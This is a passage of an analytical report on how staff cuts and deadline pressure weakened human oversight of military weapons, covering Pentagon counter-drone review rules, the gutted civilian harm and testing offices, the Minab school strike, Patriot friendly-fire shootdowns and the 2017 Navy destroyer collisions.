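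The memorandum has a reasonable purpose. Drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and lawyers are already familiar with many of the devices that could stop them. The memorandum does not require an extensive review of passive sensors, because they are not weapons, and it directs the services to share completed reviews so that they don't repeat each other's work. The word "generally" allows for exceptions in hard cases.

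An interceptor that chooses its own targets while one person supervises several launchers would be a hard case. It may be exempt from senior approval, which would leave the legal review as one of the few checks before fielding. The main dangers to bystanders are that the weapon mistakes a civilian aircraft for a hostile drone or that debris falls on people. These dangers depend a good deal on how many launchers one supervisor can watch.

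A lawyer who considered a workload trial necessary could wait for it without missing the deadline, because the ten days begin only when the necessary information arrives. But the memorandum requires reviewers and other approval authorities to treat delays as operational risks, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026). Every barrier to approval must have an owner, a timeline and a route for escalation. If an approval authority does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. A lawyer would therefore need a strong reason to delay an interceptor for a trial that no regulation requires.

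Sharing reviews carries a smaller risk. Suppose the Army staffs an interceptor with one operator per launcher, and the Air Force staffs the same interceptor with one operator for every six launchers. The Air Force's lawyers may incorporate the Army's opinion, although it does not bind them. If the Army's file did not record how many operators it used, they could not learn of the difference from the shared opinion.

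Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. The changes Vincent describes in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) concern the lawyers' role, not the deadline. The September text made a deputy general counsel responsible for keeping legal support "consistent, timely, and effective" across unmanned-systems programmes and for helping to coordinate a review before fielding. The corrected copy drops that role. The services must now send completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the counter-drone effort.

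The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change, which may be only administrative. The adviser receives the opinions after the services' lawyers have written them, and so has little direct influence on their conclusions. But the adviser belongs to a task force whose purpose is to get counter-drone systems into use quickly. The deputy general counsel would have been better placed to notice that two services had assumed different crews for the same weapon, though the text Vincent quotes did not require anyone to check.

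### Who does the reviewing

The Army has a different capacity problem, because one office in its legal headquarters conducts most of its weapons reviews. McKee and Colclough call this "a single point of failure". At a symposium in May 2025, participants discussed an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise them. Soldiers would need to update the software within hours, and a central office could not keep up if many such updates required a new legal opinion.

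The two lawyers suggest that the Army let legal advisers in the field do preliminary reviews, delegate some reviews of modified weapons to regional commands, and set up a central board that uses AI to screen and rank requests. A brigade's lawyer can see how many drones each operator is flying, which a lawyer in Washington cannot. But the brigade's lawyer also advises the commander who wants those drones in the air, and would have to tell the commander that the crew is too small.

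McKee and Colclough also want the Army to define "substantial modification" more strictly, including when retraining an approved weapon on new enemy tactics requires a new review. The Cove similarly proposes that Australia publish a rule on when to review targeting software again after its makers update or replace the underlying model. Neither proposal mentions the number of operators, but drafters could add it in one sentence.

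The services' lawyers have also faced pressure from Pentagon leaders. In February 2025 Hegseth announced that he was replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, who are responsible for weapons reviews under service rules. He said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. That September the Pentagon approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges, though these lawyers did not necessarily come from the offices that review weapons.

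Measuring how budget pressure affects weapons reviews would require knowing how many people worked on them before. The Stockholm institute asked in 2017 how many experts took part, but the Pentagon gave no number, so the evidence of lost capacity is indirect. Budget pressure is more likely to affect what the lawyers choose to raise. They have to answer the manual's three questions however little time they have, but commenting on crew size is optional. A lawyer with ten days and a superior who dislikes roadblocks has good reason to leave it out.

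## What happened to the offices that enforce the rules when staff were cut

Besides lawyers, the Pentagon relies on testers, civilian harm specialists and investigators to check how its forces use weapons. In 2025 it heavily cut the testers and civilian harm specialists but left its written rules almost unchanged. The cuts show how well such rules work once the people who apply them have gone, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of budget pressure, because not all of them were made to save money.

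### How accountability is meant to work

The first check comes before a force fields a weapon. The services' own test teams try it out, and the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the larger programmes and assesses them independently. Congress created that office in 1983 after failures such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the Washington watchdog group POGO.

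The second check comes before a strike. Civilian harm specialists help planners confirm that a target is military, draw up lists of schools and religious sites that forces must not hit, and suggest smaller weapons, as NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) describes.

After a strike, the command collects reports of civilian deaths and decides which are credible. A credible report can lead to a formal investigation, and then to discipline or prosecution. Under the principle of command responsibility, commanders answer for their own unlawful orders and for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting guidance keeps commanders responsible whatever automated tool they use.

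Liability can set a minimum standard only if somebody establishes the facts. An investigator who never asks how many drones an operator was handling cannot blame anyone for the number. Even good fact-finding may not be enough. After the Kabul strike, the Air Force inspector general established the facts, but commanders disciplined nobody.

### Building the civilian harm programme

The Kabul strike led the Pentagon to publish the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. The plan set 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined what happened to the plan.

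The plan rested on two laws and an instruction. The defence act for fiscal 2019 requires a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. The policy must include lessons learned and a publicly available way to submit allegations. The Pentagon issued this policy in December 2023 as Department of Defense Instruction 3000.17. The act for fiscal 2023 requires the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises commands.

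By February 2025 the inspector general had rated most of the objectives "mostly complete" (seven in the report's main text, six in an appendix). The Joint Staff had revised its manuals on targeting and planning, and the Army had reopened a school for red teams, groups that challenge a plan's assumptions to catch mistakes such as a misidentified target.

But the programme was already behind schedule, so some of what the Pentagon lacks today is work it had never finished. More than a dozen parts of the Pentagon had trouble hiring qualified people. The steering committee didn't settle which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years into a three-year plan. A database of civilian harm incidents, due in October 2025, was still unusable when tested.

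### How the programme shrank without a decision

In February 2025 the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed closing the centre or cutting it sharply. The Army also wanted to scrap the action plan and the instruction. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. When the inspector general reported a year later, Congress had not repealed the law and Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals.

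The programme broke down anyway. The steering committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped paying for the database, and specialists left or moved to other jobs. One command had largely given up its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025, within weeks of the proposals. An official at another command did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

The centre had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine at the end of the year, and still had nine in July 2026, according to The Intercept (2026). U.S. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, went from ten specialists to one. The Pentagon cut about 90% of the posts across several teams, leaving fewer than 20 people, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

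This is very close to the last step of the hollowing argument, in which practice changes and the text stays the same. The text even improved in one respect, since the April 2026 targeting guidance added material on civilian harm, which a Joint Staff spokesperson called an "enhanced focus".

The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon may not be complying with its own instruction, and recommended a plan to meet both laws. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, said no plan was needed because the Pentagon had appointed the official the first law requires and the centre still had full-time staff, as the second requires. The inspector general answered that the official must also oversee compliance, and that the law gives the centre specific tasks.

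The inspector general's reading is more convincing, because Congress presumably expects an office to do the tasks the law lists for it. But the law is weak because Congress, which sets the number of troops in each service every year, set no staffing level for the centre. Colby reads the law as allowing a staff of nine, and his reading would seem to allow two.

Critics have also questioned the inspector general's report. An analysis in Just Security raises doubts about that office's independence because the administration abruptly dismissed its previous head. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). Judging by both objections, if the report is biased, it probably understates the losses.

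### Who does the work now

Some of the work continues. A US official told NPR that commands were paying from their own budgets for analysts to do what the Pentagon had once planned centrally. The Joint Staff told the inspector general that it still shares lessons from past incidents with the commands, and that the Pentagon still meets its legal duties. Even before the cuts, the Joint Staff had only two posts for this work, and other staff covered the rest alongside their main jobs. The Pentagon also published a report on civilian casualties in its 2025 operations, which The Intercept (2026) covered in August.

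Software has taken over another part of the offices' work. Service members now use Palantir's Maven Smart System and a tool called AskSage to assess where civilians are, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which summarises The Intercept's reporting. These tools could replace staff in looking up schools and hospitals near a target, but they are a poor substitute for a colleague whose job is to object.

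Other duties seem to be going undone. When Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, tried to submit evidence to U.S. Southern Command about strikes on boats, the command replied that it had no infrastructure to handle such reports. The remaining staff at the centre may not investigate the largest recent incidents, according to the same account. In May 2026 the commander of the war in Iran said that the US had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The unfinished database could have helped. A force that can't confirm a report of civilian deaths is unlikely to investigate it, and without an investigation no one is held liable.

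### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Bloomberg investigation. Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175 children and teachers, as Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters.

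The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that the school had a wall around it by 2017, and painted walls and a football pitch a year later. American target data still listed the site as military. One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The attack also hit a clinic on the same base, which NPR found had had its own wall since about 2024.

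The Pentagon has not released its investigation. By September, according to officials involved in it, the work had been all but complete for several months. They described an accumulation of small errors:

- The intelligence on the site was out of date.
- The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time to finalise the list.
- Staff used Maven to prepare target lists in minutes, where the same work had once taken hours.
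- Some of them expected Maven to flag stale information. Why they expected this is unclear.
- No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding.

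The cuts came before the strike, but that does not show they caused it. They were a cause only if a full team would have reviewed this site, recognised the school, and given a warning that got the target removed from the list in time.

The easiest claim to accept is that the specialists would have recognised the school, since anyone who looked at recent images would have seen a playground. It is less certain that a full team would have looked. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. The officials blame the missing review on both the cuts and a separate decision to keep the specialists out of planning, and even ten specialists could not have caught the error if nobody had consulted them.

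If each check took 30 minutes, a modest figure assumed for illustration, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours. Ten people could finish in a little over a working week, if they had the list that early. One person would need more than twelve weeks. So cutting the team to one specialist ruled out a complete review, though a full team might also have failed on a compressed schedule.

There is also evidence against blaming the cuts. The wrong entry survived from about 2017 until 2026, including the years when the programme was growing, and an analyst had already spotted the problem without any effect. Connecting two databases might have done more to protect the school than nine extra people. The Bloomberg investigation leaves open whether a review would have been enough. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials make the stronger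 claim that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year. That may well be true of the year as a whole, but it isn't evidence about Minab.

The staff cuts may have contributed to the error, but the stale data and compressed schedule are more directly connected to it. The number of targets per reviewer had grown, though no one at Minab had too many drones to watch. The failure was one of information, as in Uruzgan and Kabul. People in the chain assumed that the software or somebody else had checked.

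The Pentagon's supporters can point out that software is now part of the remedy. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. If it works as described, it would do part of the missing specialists' job on every target, faster than any team could. Nobody outside the Pentagon has published a test of it.

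### The test office

Hegseth ordered the cuts to the operational test office in a memorandum of 27 May 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the result in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), and its figures for authorised civilian posts show how uneven the recovery has been:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
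| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other sources give a higher starting figure. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that Hegseth's order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30. All the sources give 30 as the final figure.

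The office also oversees fewer weapons programmes, 173 in 2025 compared with 265 the year before. Some programmes had ended or merged, but the office decided that others no longer needed oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The operational testing of the Army's new rifle was dropped as a result. By January 2026 the office had about half its former posts for about two-thirds of its former programmes, so each post covered roughly a third more programmes than before.

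The loss of expertise may matter more than the ratio. The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that forces could receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise, which is a problem for testing drones that an enemy will jam. The end of a support contract also interrupted access to test data for about two months.

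The office also lost rank when the order abolished its deputy directors, who belonged to the senior civilian grade. GAO found that those posts had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes, as quoted in a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). A junior tester who thinks one operator cannot judge targets from ten drones now has to tell a general so without a deputy director's backing.

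The services' own test teams know the equipment and can absorb some of the work, but they belong to the organisations that want the weapons. The remaining officers also worry that the services could avoid some tests by using a fast-track purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition. Military Times (2026) reports that programmes on that route fall outside the office's formal mandate. Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic tests of a drone bought that way, but no independent office has a clear duty to check that each operator in the trial handled a full load of drones.

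The Arms Control Association reports that the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. If Congress approved the cut and also passed the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft rules, the office would have to check autonomous weapons with a third of its previous budget.

### Three people for more than 300 projects

The Responsible AI Division helps teach Pentagon teams how to apply the department's six principles for AI. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for it in 2023. Three were filled in February 2026, according to the GAO audit of 14 October 2026, which KJZZ covered. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, or more than 100 for each filled post.

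Project officials told the auditors that more access to people who know the guidelines would help them build AI responsibly. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to address the understaffing but had not acted on it by 22 October. The auditors think the department is unlikely to fill the vacancies.

Unlike the other two offices, the division had authorised posts that the Pentagon left empty. A budget table of authorised posts would show ten posts, so checking whether the division can still enforce the rules requires counting the staff who actually work there.

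### Money or policy

Only cuts made to save money test the claim that budget pressure weakens human control. The reasons on record differ from office to office:

| Cut | Reasons on record | Did money drive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian harm teams and centre | A shift towards "lethality"; the priorities of current leaders | Mostly not |
| Army red team training | "Funding constraints", according to the Joint Staff | Partly |
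| Test office | "Redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed fielding; savings of over $300 million a year | Partly |
| Responsible AI posts | None reported | Unknown |
| About 78,000 civilian posts across the Pentagon in 2025 | A more efficient federal workforce | Largely |

The civilian harm teams are the clearest case of a cut made for policy reasons rather than to save money. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that officials received an order on the administration's first day to plan the centre's closure, as part of a wider move to let commanders concentrate on lethality. That was too soon for the order to have come from a budget review. The red team school is harder to classify. The Joint Staff blamed a shortage of money, but the school belonged to a programme that the Army was trying to abolish.

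Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* reports that Hegseth justified the test office cuts both as a way to save money and as a response to testing that slowed down weapons. The office had 94 staff before the order, according to the article, so savings of $300 million would be over $3 million per person, and most of the money must have come from contracts rather than salaries. The savings are also about 0.03% of a defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. A department short of money would be unlikely to start there, so the complaint about slow testing looks like the stronger motive.

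The general reduction in civilian staff comes closest to a test of the budget argument. In February 2025 Hegseth froze civilian hiring, so nobody could fill a vacant post without his approval. The freeze might explain the empty posts in the Responsible AI Division, although KJZZ does not make that connection. The law forbids such reductions without an analysis of their effects, which should have protected every office, but GAO found that the Pentagon had no plan to review the effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

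None of this happened under a shrinking budget. Defenders of the rules could fairly blame the damage on leaders who disliked the checks, and argue that different leaders could restore them. But these offices seem unlikely to do better when money is short, because they buy no weapons and their successes are strikes that did not happen.

### What Congress has done about it

Members of Congress have complained that the Pentagon is breaking laws that are still in force. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Warren and nine other lawmakers made a similar charge in a July letter to Hegseth, but neither complaint brought any staff back.

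Requests for information have met delays. Congress gave the test office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected its work, but the report was overdue by May 2026. The Pentagon also delayed an intelligence review connected with the Minab strike, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

The Senate committee's draft defence bill would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the Minab investigation and two others on strikes in Yemen, according to Amnesty International USA. Unlike the laws on civilian harm, that clause carries a penalty for ignoring it, which would fall on the person who made the cuts. The clause would get the documents released but would not protect staff. To protect the offices themselves, Congress would have to set a minimum number of filled posts in law and withhold money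 that the Pentagon wants whenever staffing fell below it.

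## Military crews that were cut before, on Patriot batteries and Navy destroyers

The Pentagon's cuts to its testers and civilian harm specialists are too recent to show long-term effects, but enough time has passed to see what followed two older cases. In the 1990s the US Army gave the Patriot, a missile system that can fire by itself, to crews with less experience and training, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In the 2000s the US Navy cut the crews of its destroyers, and in 2017 two of them collided with merchant ships, killing 17 sailors. The written standards stayed in force throughout both cases. The Navy was clearly trying to save money, but it is much less clear that the Army was.

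### How Patriot crews lost experience

Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. In semi-automatic mode it fires only with its operators' consent, while in automatic mode it fires unless they stop it.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Safeguard's users could tolerate a high risk of error because they would have needed it only in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and are easier to confuse with targets. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance for crews was not to use automatic mode.

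That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. The Army was pleased with the results, although some scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. Hawley recalls that the Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less.

According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Patriot's developers assumed automation would lower training requirements. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) But Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, explain that automation often raises them, because an operator who supervises a computer has to understand it well enough to notice when it is wrong and still be able to do the job by hand. They also cite a warning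 that automated systems may be "riding on the skills" of people who learned the work manually. If so, a service can cut training for several years without seeing any harm, because its older operators still know what to look for.

The gap in training was large by the time anyone measured it. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, compared Patriot crews with people in similar jobs:

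| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer in charge of firing | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer in charge of firing | At least 31 months |
| US civilian air traffic controller for long-distance flights | 28–40 months |

The American military figures are estimates from people who knew the training, and the Israeli and civilian figures include long periods of supervised work. The researchers do not claim that either longer programme is the right length. They add that more than half of the enlisted soldiers' initial course covered maintenance, not fighting an air battle.

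Personnel rules make longer preparation expensive. Suppose an officer spends 36 months with Patriot before moving to another post. Eight months of preparation leaves 28 months of qualified service, while 31 months leaves five. With 31 months of preparation, the Army would need about seven officers to keep one qualified, compared with one or two now. It could avoid much of that expense by keeping people in the job longer, but Hawley observed in 2017 that the Army still reassigned crews before they became fully proficient.

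### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a nearby Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributory causes. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's radio query automatically, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery's computer defined anti-radiation missiles too broadly for the threat from Iraq, because its definition covered weapons from all over the world. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on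 a radio relay and could see less of the surrounding airspace. The crew also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification check.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley puts it at under ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement, but neither account explains the difference. Either way, the crew had little time to question the classification. The British inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system, so more time would have helped only if their training had encouraged them to use it.

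After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they ordered batteries to keep the computer in automatic mode but the launchers on standby. This amounted to supervision by consent, because no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready.

In April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, he wanted only to prepare for a possible engagement and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, its missile homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

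The officer had therefore given the order that released the weapon without realising that it was an approval to fire, so the arrangement did not meet the information condition for real control. On paper, it was stricter than the one that had failed with the Tornado.

### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and none caused damage or deaths. The board's count of three friendly-fire incidents includes one in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

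The board identified three shortfalls:

- **Identification.** The encrypted system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the will and support to fix it.
- **Shared awareness.** Patriot, warning aircraft and Navy ships exchanged much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone".
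- **Operating philosophy.** The software, displays and procedures suited a heavy missile attack. In the actual war, about 41,000 friendly flights shared the sky with nine enemy missiles.

The third shortfall is the most relevant to human control, as a simple calculation shows. If the software mistakes one flight in every 20,500 for a missile, it is right about friendly aircraft more than 99.99% of the time and makes two such mistakes over 41,000 flights. If it also detects all nine real missiles, it flags 11 targets in total. An operator who has heard that the system is almost never wrong will trust it, yet nearly one in five of its recommendations to fire is wrong. That matches the US record of 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. The calculation is simplified, because many flights never came near a battery and the computer may have misclassified aircraft that crews did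 not fire on.

A crew that understood this would question each warning. The Army's culture taught the opposite, and its own board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising rote drills over judgment. Hawley quotes the board's verdict that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard", and adds that the Army tended to place inexperienced people in the key control posts. In a 2003 briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army also admitted that officers had trained for 12 years mainly on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

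Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 paper arguing against relying on automatic mode. He had reason to read the events as proof that he was right, but the Defense Science Board also concluded that operators trusted the software too much and needed more control. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

US Central Command concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had acted "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But after the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The officials who had shortened the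 training and moved experienced people elsewhere did not face a reprimand.

### A rule that a "warm body" could satisfy

Patriot and other air defence systems already had to operate under "positive human control", a phrase that nobody had clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army built or used them, and officials were satisfied as long as there was a "warm body" at the console. He concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

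The law he cites as the source of the requirement is narrower than his account suggests. It bars funding for certain strategic missile defences that could start an attack without "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". It deals with missiles early in their flight, so its text does not cover Patriot. His evidence therefore concerns how officials understood a general obligation, not a breach of that law.

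Hawley and colleagues proposed a stricter meaning of positive control. A decision to fire, or not to fire, would have to come from conscious problem solving and not from uncritical agreement with the computer. Supervision also had to be "actual and not theoretical". These Army researchers drew something close to the distinction between real and nominal control six years before the first version of Directive 3000.09.

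### How far money was a cause

There is little evidence of budget pressure on Patriot. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not mention crew numbers or operator costs. The Army Research Laboratory's reports describe crews with less training and experience, but not smaller ones. They blame overconfidence after 1991, training habits and the Army's practice of rotating people through jobs.

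Money comes up mainly in explanations of why the Army did not repair the system. According to Hawley, programme offices watch schedule and funding, and by the time of a serious test there is rarely time or money to redesign anything. The Army also shrank by more than a third in the decade after the Cold War, so a wish to save on training is plausible, but none of these sources documents it.

Patriot is a better example of how supervision becomes nominal than of why it does. The Army let its operators' skills decline because the machine seemed to make those skills unnecessary. It did not assign more vehicles to each operator or change the rule.

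More people at the console wouldn't have lengthened the time available either, since that depends on the speed of the incoming missile, but they might have supplied better information. One of the Army's later changes was to put a larger coordination centre in the battalion command post. Hawley quotes the reasoning, which was that "two people inside a van" could no longer run such a battle.

### What the Army changed

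The quickest change came from the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries. After the second shootdown, it withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence, so a battery needed specific permission for each shot. The rule protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can obtain permission, so in Hawley's view it took Patriot "out of the fight". No more Iraqi missiles came, but against an enemy with a larger stock the rule could have led to deaths on the ground, as defenders of automation can fairly point out.

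The Army added checks to the chain of decisions, taught trainees how to question the computer's classification, and included situations like those of 2003 in training. But it did not substantially lengthen the courses, and crews still did not stay in the job long enough.

Hawley's team took part as evaluators in a 2006 test of new Patriot software. The unit completed its scheduled training events without reaching the required standard, and Hawley writes that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft like those in Iraq were "still all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the software demanded more of operators than the training standard provided, yet the request to release it mostly ignored these problems. After earlier tests, officials had also labelled human errors as training problems that units could fix later, but most were never addressed. Ten years after the 2006 test,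 similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script.

### Smaller crews on destroyers

Between about 2003 and 2012, the Navy tried to save money on personnel through a policy called "optimal manning", which reduced crews on the assumption that new technology and better working methods would make up for the missing sailors. In May 2017, a month before the first collision, a GAO audit found that personnel spending had fallen for most types of ship, but maintenance costs had risen by more than the savings and the repair backlog had grown. GAO later told Congress that no sound analysis had supported the cuts.

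A planning assumption helped to make the smaller crews look sufficient. The Navy calculates how many sailors a ship needs by dividing the hours of work on board by the hours of productive work it expects from each sailor:

sailors needed = weekly hours of work/weekly productive hours per sailor

In 2002 the Navy raised the number of hours it expected each sailor to work from 67 a week to 70. A ship with 18,760 hours of weekly work needs 280 sailors at 67 hours but only 268 at 70. The requirement fell by 12 sailors even though the ship had the same amount of work and no new machines.

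The Navy's model allowed each sailor about 80 hours on duty a week at sea, including watches, training and other duties, but a 2014 Navy study found sailors working 108. At 80 hours each, the same work would have needed about a third more people. Working 108 hours a week leaves less than nine hours a day for sleeping, eating and everything else.

Destroyer crew sizes are written down, unlike the number of vehicles a drone operator may handle, but the Navy could still lower them by changing an input to the calculation. A staffing formula based on the minutes each check takes would have the same weakness.

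### How ships sailed with expired certifications

The Navy also had a performance standard that required crews to pass periodic certifications in seamanship and in each kind of warfare. A ship that failed to renew a certification was not supposed to count as ready for the corresponding missions.

In 2015, two years before the collisions, GAO reported that destroyers based in Japan were in such demand that their schedules had no dedicated training periods. By June 2017, 37% of the warfare certifications for cruisers and destroyers based there had expired, more than five times the share in 2015, but the ships kept sailing.

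A ship could keep operating after a certification lapsed if a higher command approved a risk assessment mitigation plan. In the plan, officers described the missing training, listed steps to reduce the danger and asked the command to accept the remaining risk. The procedure was legitimate, and a plan for a single ship might well have been sensible, since a ship with an experienced crew does not become unsafe on the day a certificate expires.

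The plans became a problem as they accumulated. The commanders who approved them were short of ships, and refusing a plan meant telling a superior that a mission would not happen. Each approval brought an immediate benefit, while the danger was spread over months and hard to see. The Navy's strategic review after the collisions described the result as a "normalization of deviation", in which people work below a standard until doing so seems normal.

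The waiver in Directive 3000.09 also leaves the standard intact, but officials would presumably grant it rarely, while the Navy renewed its exceptions ship by ship. A closer parallel to the Navy's exceptions would be a rule that let each drone unit apply to exceed its tested number of vehicles per operator. If wartime commanders decided on the applications, they would have the same reason to approve each one.

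### The Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain

Early on 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with the container ship ACX Crystal off Japan. Seven sailors died in a flooded sleeping area. Under the rules of navigation, the Fitzgerald had to give way. The officer in charge on the bridge did not manoeuvre in time and did not call the captain, though the captain's standing orders required that call. The bridge and the ship's combat information centre, which had its own radar displays, shared too little information with each other.

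On 21 August, the USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore. Ten sailors died in the Navy's worst accident in four decades, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flawed software contributes to military accidents. The sailor at the helm was struggling to control both course and speed in a crowded channel, so the captain ordered a second sailor to take over the speed. Using the ship's touchscreen controls, the crew unknowingly transferred steering to the second station as well, and the helmsman thought the steering had failed. While trying to recover, the crew slowed one propeller shaft but not the other, which turned the ship further into the tanker's path.

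The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, weighed the causes of the two collisions differently:

| Possible cause | Fitzgerald | John S. McCain |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by the bridge team | Probable cause: failed to act early to avoid the other ship | Contributed: lost track of the situation and did not follow the emergency procedure for steering |
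| Training and oversight by the Navy | Contributed | Probable cause |
| Fatigue | Contributed, through the Navy's poor management of it | Investigators found the crew short of sleep, but the main finding does not name it |
| Design of the controls | Not named | Contributed: a backup steering mode allowed an accidental transfer |
| Too few sailors | Not named | Not named |

The last row weakens the argument that the collisions show the damage done by crew cuts. Investigators did not conclude that either ship would have avoided its accident with more sailors. The Fitzgerald had enough people awake to see the container ship, but they failed to talk to one another. Some of the McCain's watch had recently transferred from a ship whose controls worked differently, so adding similarly untrained sailors would not have helped.

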